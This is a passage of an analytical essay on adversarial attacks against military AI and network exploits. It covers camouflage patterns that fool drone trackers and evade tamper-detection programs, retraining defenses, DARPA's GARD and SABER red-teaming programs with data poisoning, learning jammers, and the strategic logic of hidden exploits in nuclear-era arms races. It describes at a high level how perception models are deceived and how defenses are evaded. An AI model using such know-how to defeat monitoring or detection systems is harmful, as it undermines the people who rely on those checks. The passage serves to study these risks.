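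Many published tests are further from combat than this one. The "real-world" part of *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used camouflage printed on 1:24 scale model cars, which are about 20 cm long.

### How the defenses did

Xie and colleagues tested the umbrella against two programs that look for signs of tampering. PercepGuard checks whether the tracked box moves the way a pedestrian would. It raised the alarm 61 percent of the time against the basic pattern, but less than 3 percent of the time after they redesigned the pattern with this kind of check in mind. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate detector and checks the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 89 percent for the basic pattern to 52 percent for the redesigned one, which was lower than its 66 percent rate for ordinary umbrellas.

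Retraining the detector may work better. Wang and colleagues developed a method for users who have only a few hundred labeled images from the place where the camera will operate. They blacked out everything except the cars in the training images and put random patches on the cars, which taught the detector to rely on more of the car and less of the street. They also mixed the original images back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out scenes might treat anything that isn't black as a car.

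The retrained detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on ordinary images, and under attack it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defenses. Wang and colleagues tested it against attackers who didn't know about the defense and against attackers who had the retrained model and could design patches for it. They report that tests with printed patches confirmed the gain. This is encouraging, especially since many older defenses made detectors worse on ordinary images. But 0.32 is the best case, and it measures confidence, not the share of cars found. The main experiments also used a fixed camera above a street, which has a steadier view than a drone over a battlefield would.

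### From GARD to SABER

The Pentagon has funded research on this problem since at least 2019, when DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. Earlier defenses mostly protected against particular attacks known in advance, and GARD was meant to produce defenses that worked against many kinds. The public tools it helped build include Armory, a test bed where researchers can try a defense against known attacks and vary the scenario, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that Armory uses (DARPA, 2021).

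GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). DARPA sponsored the program, and Turek's assessment did not include a success rate. *SABER*, DARPA's description of its next program, says that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Both statements can be true, because a defense can be the best available in the laboratory while its value in combat is unknown.

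DARPA's SABER program is building a team to attack the military's own AI systems. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the program "is not interested in defense", although the attackers will share what they learn with the defenders. The team may use printed patches, cyber attack and electronic attack, as long as the attack affects the AI. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes program manager Nathaniel Bastian as saying that research had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, sensors, data links or training data.

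The test design addresses several weaknesses of the academic experiments. Attackers will get different levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, which should show how much an enemy gains by capturing a system. They will have to affect more than one type of sensor, and the exercises will include poisoned data. DARPA also plans to measure whether an attack changes the decisions of the person supervising the machine. An attack that lowers a detector's confidence in identifying a car may not matter if the operator can still see the car on the screen.

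SABER has no public results yet. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) set out a 24-month program. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February 2026 that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, mainly for physical attacks. The plan Bastian described has four months of preparation and nine months of exercises with ground vehicles before the first drone tests. If the schedule began with these contracts, the drone tests will start in the spring of 2027 at the earliest. The public may not learn much from them, because the exercises require a security clearance and DARPA must approve anything the contractors publish.

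### Jammers and radars that learn

Machine learning is also useful in the older contest between jammers and radars. A conventional jammer measures a signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing, looks for a match in a library, and uses the response that engineers have chosen for that radar. It has no good response if it finds no match, as with the Russian S-300 radar that F-35s failed to identify in 2022. A learning system could compare the new signal with all those it has encountered and estimate what the radar is doing, such as searching the sky or guiding a missile. It could then try the response most likely to work and monitor what the radar does next.

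A jammer that learns during combat may need more time than its aircraft has. If it has ten possible responses and needs to try each one 50 times, at half a second a try, finding the best takes 250 seconds. A jet at 900 km/h flies more than 60 km in that time. The jammer would therefore have to do most of its learning beforehand, from recordings or simulated radars, and use the first seconds of the encounter only to adjust.

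Feedback is also harder to get than in the umbrella tests, where anyone could see the drone coming closer. The jammer's crew can't see the enemy's screen, so they have to infer success from the radar's signal, for example if it switches from tracking back to searching. A radar crew that suspected they were doing this could have the radar behave as if a useless response had worked. The jammer would then learn that the response was effective, much like a detector trained on poisoned data learns false patterns.

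A radar can also adapt, by moving to the frequencies with the least interference. Suppose it can use ten channels and the jammer can cover one at a time. If the radar uses its best channel 40 percent of the time, a jammer that learns this pattern can hit the right channel 40 percent of the time. If the radar picks at random, the jammer can't do better than 10 percent, however much it learns. To cover all ten channels at once, the jammer has to put a tenth of its power on each. By the fourth-root rule for a jammer that stays at a distance, the radar then reaches about 1.8 times as far as it would with the jammer's full power on its channel.

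A radar that chooses channels at random gives up its best channel most of the time, so the jammer gains something even when the radar avoids it. The example suggests that learning helps most against an opponent with fixed habits, and less once both sides can learn.

### The same mistake in every drone

Copying one model onto thousands of drones is easy, but the copies share its weaknesses. Suppose a camouflage pattern makes a drone miss a vehicle 40 percent of the time. If ten drones fail independently, the chance that all ten miss is about one in 10,000. If they all run the same model and whatever fools one fools the rest, the chance is still 40 percent. The real chance would be somewhere in between, because drones approach at different angles and in different light, but sending more of them would help much less than if they failed independently.

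Using different models across a fleet might not solve this. The clothing pattern that Yan and colleagues designed to fool one detector fooled some others just as often. Tracking software seems more varied. On trackers other than the one it was designed for, the strongest umbrella pattern worked only 4 percent of the time, and the most widely effective pattern worked only 18 percent of the time. A military would have to test whether its models fail on different images before relying on variety.

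Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker could buy a drone and reverse-engineer its tracker. An enemy could do the same with a captured weapon, and jamming brings some drones down without exploding them. A military can therefore reasonably assume, as most of these experiments do, that a determined enemy will eventually have full knowledge of the model.

A weapon with several types of sensor is harder to deceive. A printed pattern that hides a soldier from an ordinary camera doesn't hide body heat, and a thermal blanket doesn't change the echo a vehicle returns to a radar. Fooling all the sensors takes a more elaborate and expensive disguise. The designers still have to decide what the weapon does when its sensors give conflicting readings. If any one sensor can trigger an attack, a decoy has to fool only one, and if all of them must detect a target, a real target has to hide from only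 one.

A human who chooses the target provides a different kind of check against deception. With the terminal guidance used in Ukraine, a strange pattern on a truck's roof wouldn't stop the pilot from recognizing the truck, so the pattern would have to break the computer's lock in the last few seconds. A drone that searches on its own has no pilot to recognize the truck. AI sensors therefore make deception easier mostly in weapons that find their own targets, which jamming may encourage.

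Patches may not stay effective for long. Each one protects only the vehicle that carries it, whereas a small jammer can protect everything within a few hundred meters. An army that wanted to hide a thousand trucks would have to cover a thousand roofs, and the enemy would soon have photographs of them. If the enemy's engineers could label those photographs and reach their drones, they could add the images to the training set and send every drone the new model. If the pattern were distinctive enough, the new model could learn to treat it as a sign of a truck.

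## A Cold War secret, and why hidden exploits distort an arms race

A flaw in an enemy's command network can stay useful for years as long as the enemy doesn't know that anyone has found it, whereas a camouflage pattern that fools a drone starts to lose its value once the enemy photographs it. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly planned to exploit flaws in the Soviet command network to cut leaders off from their forces at the start of a war. A spy gave the plans for this program, code-named Canopy Wing, to East Germany, and the Soviet Union could then fix the flaws.

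### What Canopy Wing reportedly was

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) lists the program's reported features. American planners wanted to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack so that the Soviets could not counterattack. They would short-circuit equipment with carbon-fiber particles, much as graphite bombs do, and destroy command bunkers with precision weapons. They would use computers to imitate the voices of Soviet controllers and give false orders to aircraft and submarines. For jamming, they would use the transmitters of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America, American stations that broadcast to the Soviet bloc. Most of this was electronic attack and bombing, but Gartzke and Lindsay think hackers could now do much of it with more stealth and precision.

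The evidence is thin and comes from East German intelligence sources. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) says only that the United States "allegedly" developed the program. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, an East German officer obtained the documents, allegedly from a source in NATO. The most likely source is James Hall, an American signals analyst who worked at a US listening post in West Berlin from 1982 to 1985 and sold secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union from 1983 to 1988.

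Historians have few records to check the story against. East Germany's main foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its archive as the state collapsed in 1989 and 1990. A surviving database describes many of its reports but doesn't contain them. In 1992 the German office that held the secret police's files returned almost everything Hall had copied, some 13,000 pages, to the US National Security Agency. The East German service also never obtained reliable information on NATO's nuclear targets, so getting a plan this sensitive would have been unusual. But Moscow was ready to believe such a plan existed. Records in the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describe RYAN, a Soviet program to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, which East German intelligence supported.

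Green and Long write that the Soviet Union "may have" fixed the weaknesses in its strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. Nobody has shown publicly that it did, or that Canopy Wing would have worked if it hadn't.

Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the program was meant to support a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. They argue that blinding the Soviet Union without destroying its missiles would have achieved little, because Soviet commanders would have restored their communications and rushed to get ready to launch, changing the equipment that the attack relied on in the process. The United States would therefore have had one chance to use its exploits, and a strong reason to use them as part of a massive attack. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on a list of features rather than a war plan, and the same tools would have been useful in a war that had already begun.

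A better-documented case ended similarly. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret so that the Soviet Union wouldn't build quieter ones. Green and Long report that a spy ring gave the secret away, that the Soviet Union then built quieter submarines, and that the United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

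### Why an exploit makes a poor threat

To deter an enemy, a country has to convince it that an attack would go badly. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph their bases. It lost little by showing them, because knowing about a nuclear missile doesn't help much in stopping one.

By contrast, if the owner of an exploit describes it in enough detail to be believed, the enemy can find the flaw and fix it. If the owner leaves out the details, the threat sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but software makers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Brokers sell unknown flaws for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a flaw is worth almost nothing once it is public.

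The rule has exceptions. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while feeding it false information about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, also uses the F-117 and B-2 as case studies in revealing a weapon for strategic advantage. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, says more generally that a country can reveal what it can do and still hide the technical data. But this is easier with an aircraft than with an exploit, because a network administrator who knows of a break-in can start checking logs and replacing equipment.

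Another exception is when the enemy would be slow to respond. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. Green and Long suggest that it could take this risk because changing the Soviet air defense force's procedures and encryption would have been expensive and the force's bureaucracy was likely to resist. They later concluded in *Conceal or Reveal?* that countries are more likely to reveal a secret capability if someone could duplicate it anyway and if the enemy may not be able to counter it. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the further risk that the technology will spread.

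Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, argues that revealing a secret can be useful when it substitutes for military action, makes a nuclear standoff less risky, or makes up for weakness on the battlefield. Joshua Rovner goes further, arguing that countries use network attacks openly and suffer little for it. Buchanan (2017) rejects that claim in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*. American officials evidently see some value in publicity, since they have boasted about the attacks on Venezuela and Iran, but they have kept the methods secret.

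### Misjudging the balance

If each side hides its best exploits, neither knows how strong the other is. A simple bargaining model shows when this could cause a war. Suppose two countries dispute something worth V to each of them, and one of them secretly holds an exploit. No deal will satisfy both if

p − q > (a + b) / V

where p is the holder's estimate of its own chance of winning, q is its rival's estimate of that same chance, and a and b are what each side expects a war to cost it.

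Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each side expects a war to cost it 20. The rival thinks the two are evenly matched. If the exploit raises the holder's chance of winning to 80 percent, the gap between their estimates is 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.4, and a deal is still possible. If it raises the chance to 95 percent, the gap is 0.45, and the holder expects more from fighting than its rival will offer. The holder can't close the gap by revealing the exploit, because the rival could then fix the flaw.

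A modest exploit is therefore unlikely to cause a war on its own, and the more destructive a war would be, the larger the gap has to be to cause one. A nuclear war would be so destructive that there should always be a deal both sides prefer to fighting. Gartzke and Lindsay worry about a different failure, in which a country doesn't know that an intruder has disabled its missiles. It stands firm in a crisis because it expects the other side to back down, but the other side knows the missiles are disabled and stands firm too.

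Countries have long misjudged even weapons they can see, and hidden exploits make this problem worse. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships, with missiles and guns crowded onto their decks, looked invincible next to American ships that kept superior missiles inside the hull. Indian pilots apparently misjudged the PL-15, a missile Pakistan had openly bought.

The holder may be wrong about its own strength too. Green and Long report that even in classified US wargames, many players lack clearance for the most secret programs. One wargamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust" because players have to trust that they exist and will work. Holmes adds that a force can't get good at using a weapon it never practices with. In the bargaining model, an overconfident holder is dangerous because only its belief in its chances matters until the fighting starts.

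### Treaties with nothing to count

Cold War nuclear treaties limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines. Inspectors could not verify a limit of, say, 50 exploits per country, because an exploit is knowledge and code that its owner can copy in seconds and keep on any computer. An inspector who saw an exploit would also learn how to fix the flaw or use it.

Arms control treaties have never counted jammers either, and they still limited missiles. But exploits could undermine limits on other weapons. For example, a treaty that leaves each side 1,000 warheads means little if one side can stop the other from launching its own.

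Countries could instead agree not to attack certain targets, starting with each other's nuclear command systems. But the victim of an intrusion can't tell a spy from an attacker, because someone who only wants to read messages may use the same access as someone who wants to block them. Countries do sometimes sign agreements they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale. A country could also secretly break a ban on attacking nuclear command systems, though both sides would have a strong interest in obeying it.

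### Using an exploit before it expires

An exploit can stop working even if its owner keeps it secret. Someone else may find the flaw, or the enemy may replace the equipment for unrelated reasons. If the chance of this is h each month, the chance that the exploit still works after t months is (1 − h)^t.

| Chance of losing the exploit each month | Still works after one year | Still works after two years |
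|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 62% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% |

A commander who has one exploit and expects a war within two years may therefore prefer to fight sooner. Gartzke and Lindsay see this "use or lose" pressure in Canopy Wing.

The pressure to attack before an exploit expires is easy to exaggerate. An expiring exploit is a reason to start a war early only for a leader who already thinks war is likely, and few leaders would go to war just to avoid wasting one. The pressure also depends on having few exploits. If a country has ten, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being lost each month, the chance of losing all ten within a year is less than one in 2,000. In practice the risks wouldn't be independent, since a new enemy command network could close several exploits at once. The pressure is therefore strongest when a country learns that its enemy is about to replace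 its equipment.

### Power that depends on networks

Jacquelyn Schneider, an American political scientist, described what she calls the capability-vulnerability paradox in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016). Linking sensors, commanders and weapons makes a military stronger but also dependent on those links, so an enemy has more to gain by attacking them first. The networked side knows this, so it also has a reason to strike first, while its network still works.

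Suppose a modern force has a strength of 100 with its network and 40 without it, while an older force has 60 with its network and 50 without it. If the modern force disables the other's network first, it fights at 100 against 50, but if the older force strikes first, it fights at 60 against 40. Although the modern force is much stronger when both networks work, whichever side attacks first may win.

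Backups can remove the incentive to strike first. If the modern force accepted a lower peak strength of 90 so that it kept 70 without its network, the older force would gain no lead by striking first. Iran gave local commanders authority to fire without orders, and they were still firing after 40 days of American and Israeli attacks. Russian hackers found few ways into Ukraine's older equipment. An attacker also has to be confident that the attack will work, and the Viasat hack is a reason for caution because it succeeded technically but hardly affected the invasion. Gartzke and Lindsay add that blinding an opponent could sometimes discourage war, if it mainly hampers the side that was planning to attack. The paradox therefore applies best to militaries that rely on a network without a backup.

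### When the same sensors warn of nuclear attack

A satellite that detects missile launches can warn of both nuclear and conventional attacks. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that an enemy might attack such a sensor to help its conventional missiles get through, and that the victim could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Even an intruder who only wanted to spy might appear to be preparing to disable the system.

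The American warning system has produced false alarms without enemy interference. Gartzke and Lindsay describe several that faulty computer parts caused at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack. Another time, someone mistakenly loaded a nuclear war training tape into the live system. If accidents can cause false alarms, an intruder might be able to cause them deliberately. In 1979 a US Air Force group called the warning and communications systems "fragile", and a 2015 audit found that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain".

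But NORAD recognized its mistakes in time. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) also considers it operationally difficult for an intruder to get in, avoid detection and predict how the system would respond. It isn't clear how a government would react to such an attack, either. The political scientist Stephen Cimbala thinks that a government facing sudden holes in its warning system might strike first. Gartzke and Lindsay reply that it might equally conclude that it was weaker than it had thought, and compromise. They consider an intrusion more dangerous if the victim never notices it.

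Schneider and two colleagues studied the question in a wargame with 580 players and published the results as *Hacking Nuclear Stability* in 2023. Players who feared that their nuclear command system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Those who held an exploit against the other side's system were more dangerous, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack enemy forces more aggressively. Vulnerable players were also inclined to let subordinates or machines make launch decisions, much as jamming has encouraged Ukraine to let drones steer themselves. Players in a game don't face real annihilation, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of what a president would do.

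Real attacks on nuclear-armed countries have so far ended without nuclear use. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that warns of incoming nuclear missiles, and the *Washington Post* reported that this alarmed American officials. India attacked Pakistani air defense radars a year later. Both attackers used drones, and the victims could see and assess the damage. A radar that went blank for no apparent reason might be harder to interpret.

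### How open American weapons are

The best public evidence on whether weapons have such flaws comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that Pentagon testers found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team got into a weapon's computers in an hour and had full control within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

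Some program officials called the tests unrealistic, and they were partly right, because a tester may start with access that an enemy would first have to gain. But the testers mostly used simple tools, and a foreign intelligence service would have better ones and more time. Most discouragingly, testers who returned to one program found that it had fixed only one of the 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment.

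In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that three of the five weapons contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. A manufacturer has little reason to provide security that its contract doesn't require, and the Pentagon may have to pay extra to add it later. GAO's 2025 review found that major weapons programs still in development expected to take almost 12 years, on average, to deliver a first usable version. By then, some of the software and chips chosen at the start will be out of date.

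### AI and the supply of flaws

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In a DARPA competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems searched widely used software in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and also found 18 that were already in the software.

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. Within five days attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, SC Media UK reported, but there were no reports of mass attacks. Those who patched first seem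 to have narrowly beaten the attackers.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on a more fundamental problem. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before issuing the statement, which did not name the algorithms or describe the methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

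The statement is the kind of partial disclosure that Green and Long recommend, except that it is meant to get people to fix the problem. It may also help attackers, who now know that there is something to find. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but two laboratories making such discoveries at about the same time suggests that a government can't count on being the only one to know about a flaw. Other discoverers could raise the monthly risk in the table above from 5 percent to 10, which would cut an exploit's chance of lasting a year from 54 percent to 28.

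When exploits stay usable for less time, the pressure to use them early grows. But losing one matters less if AI can find a replacement within days. The pressure would then fall on countries with few exploits and weak AI, while those with the best models could wait.

### Who gains from faster discovery

Whether attackers or defenders benefit depends largely on how long repairs take. If attackers learn of r flaws a year in a system, and the owner takes T years to repair each one, the number they can use at any time averages

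N = r × T

Suppose AI raises the number of flaws that attackers find from 2 a year to 20. A website that patches each flaw within a week would have an average of 0.4 open at a time, up from 0.04. A weapon that takes 18 months to update would have 30, up from 3. Attackers need only one usable flaw, so faster discovery helps them much more against the weapon.

The formula leaves out the owner's advantage in having the weapon's source code. The owner can search it with AI before the weapon enters service, when repairs are cheapest, and a flaw removed then never becomes an exploit. Attackers usually have to steal the software or capture the weapon first, as Ukraine did when it took apart Russian antennas. Old code also has a limited number of flaws, so the rate of discovery should eventually fall. But finding more flaws with AI won't help an owner who doesn't fix the known ones, as in the program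 that had fixed one in 20.

Militaries can move faster when they have to, as the three-month fixes for the JDAM and Lima showed. Ukraine's complaints about Excalibur reportedly went unanswered, so the 18-month delay in the example is partly a matter of priorities. War makes repairs more urgent, but an attacker still has the first few weeks to use an exploit before the repairs arrive.

AI therefore probably helps attackers against weapons already in service, and helps the owners of new weapons who search the code before fielding them. For some years most militaries will have far more of the old weapons. Cryptography will be especially slow to replace, because an older radio or missile may have its encryption built into its circuits, where a software update can't change it. A military would have to recall and refit the equipment or accept the risk. Nuclear command systems also use old equipment,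 and the stakes are very high. Lindsay warns that replacing this equipment with modern digital technology makes the systems' security a more pressing concern.
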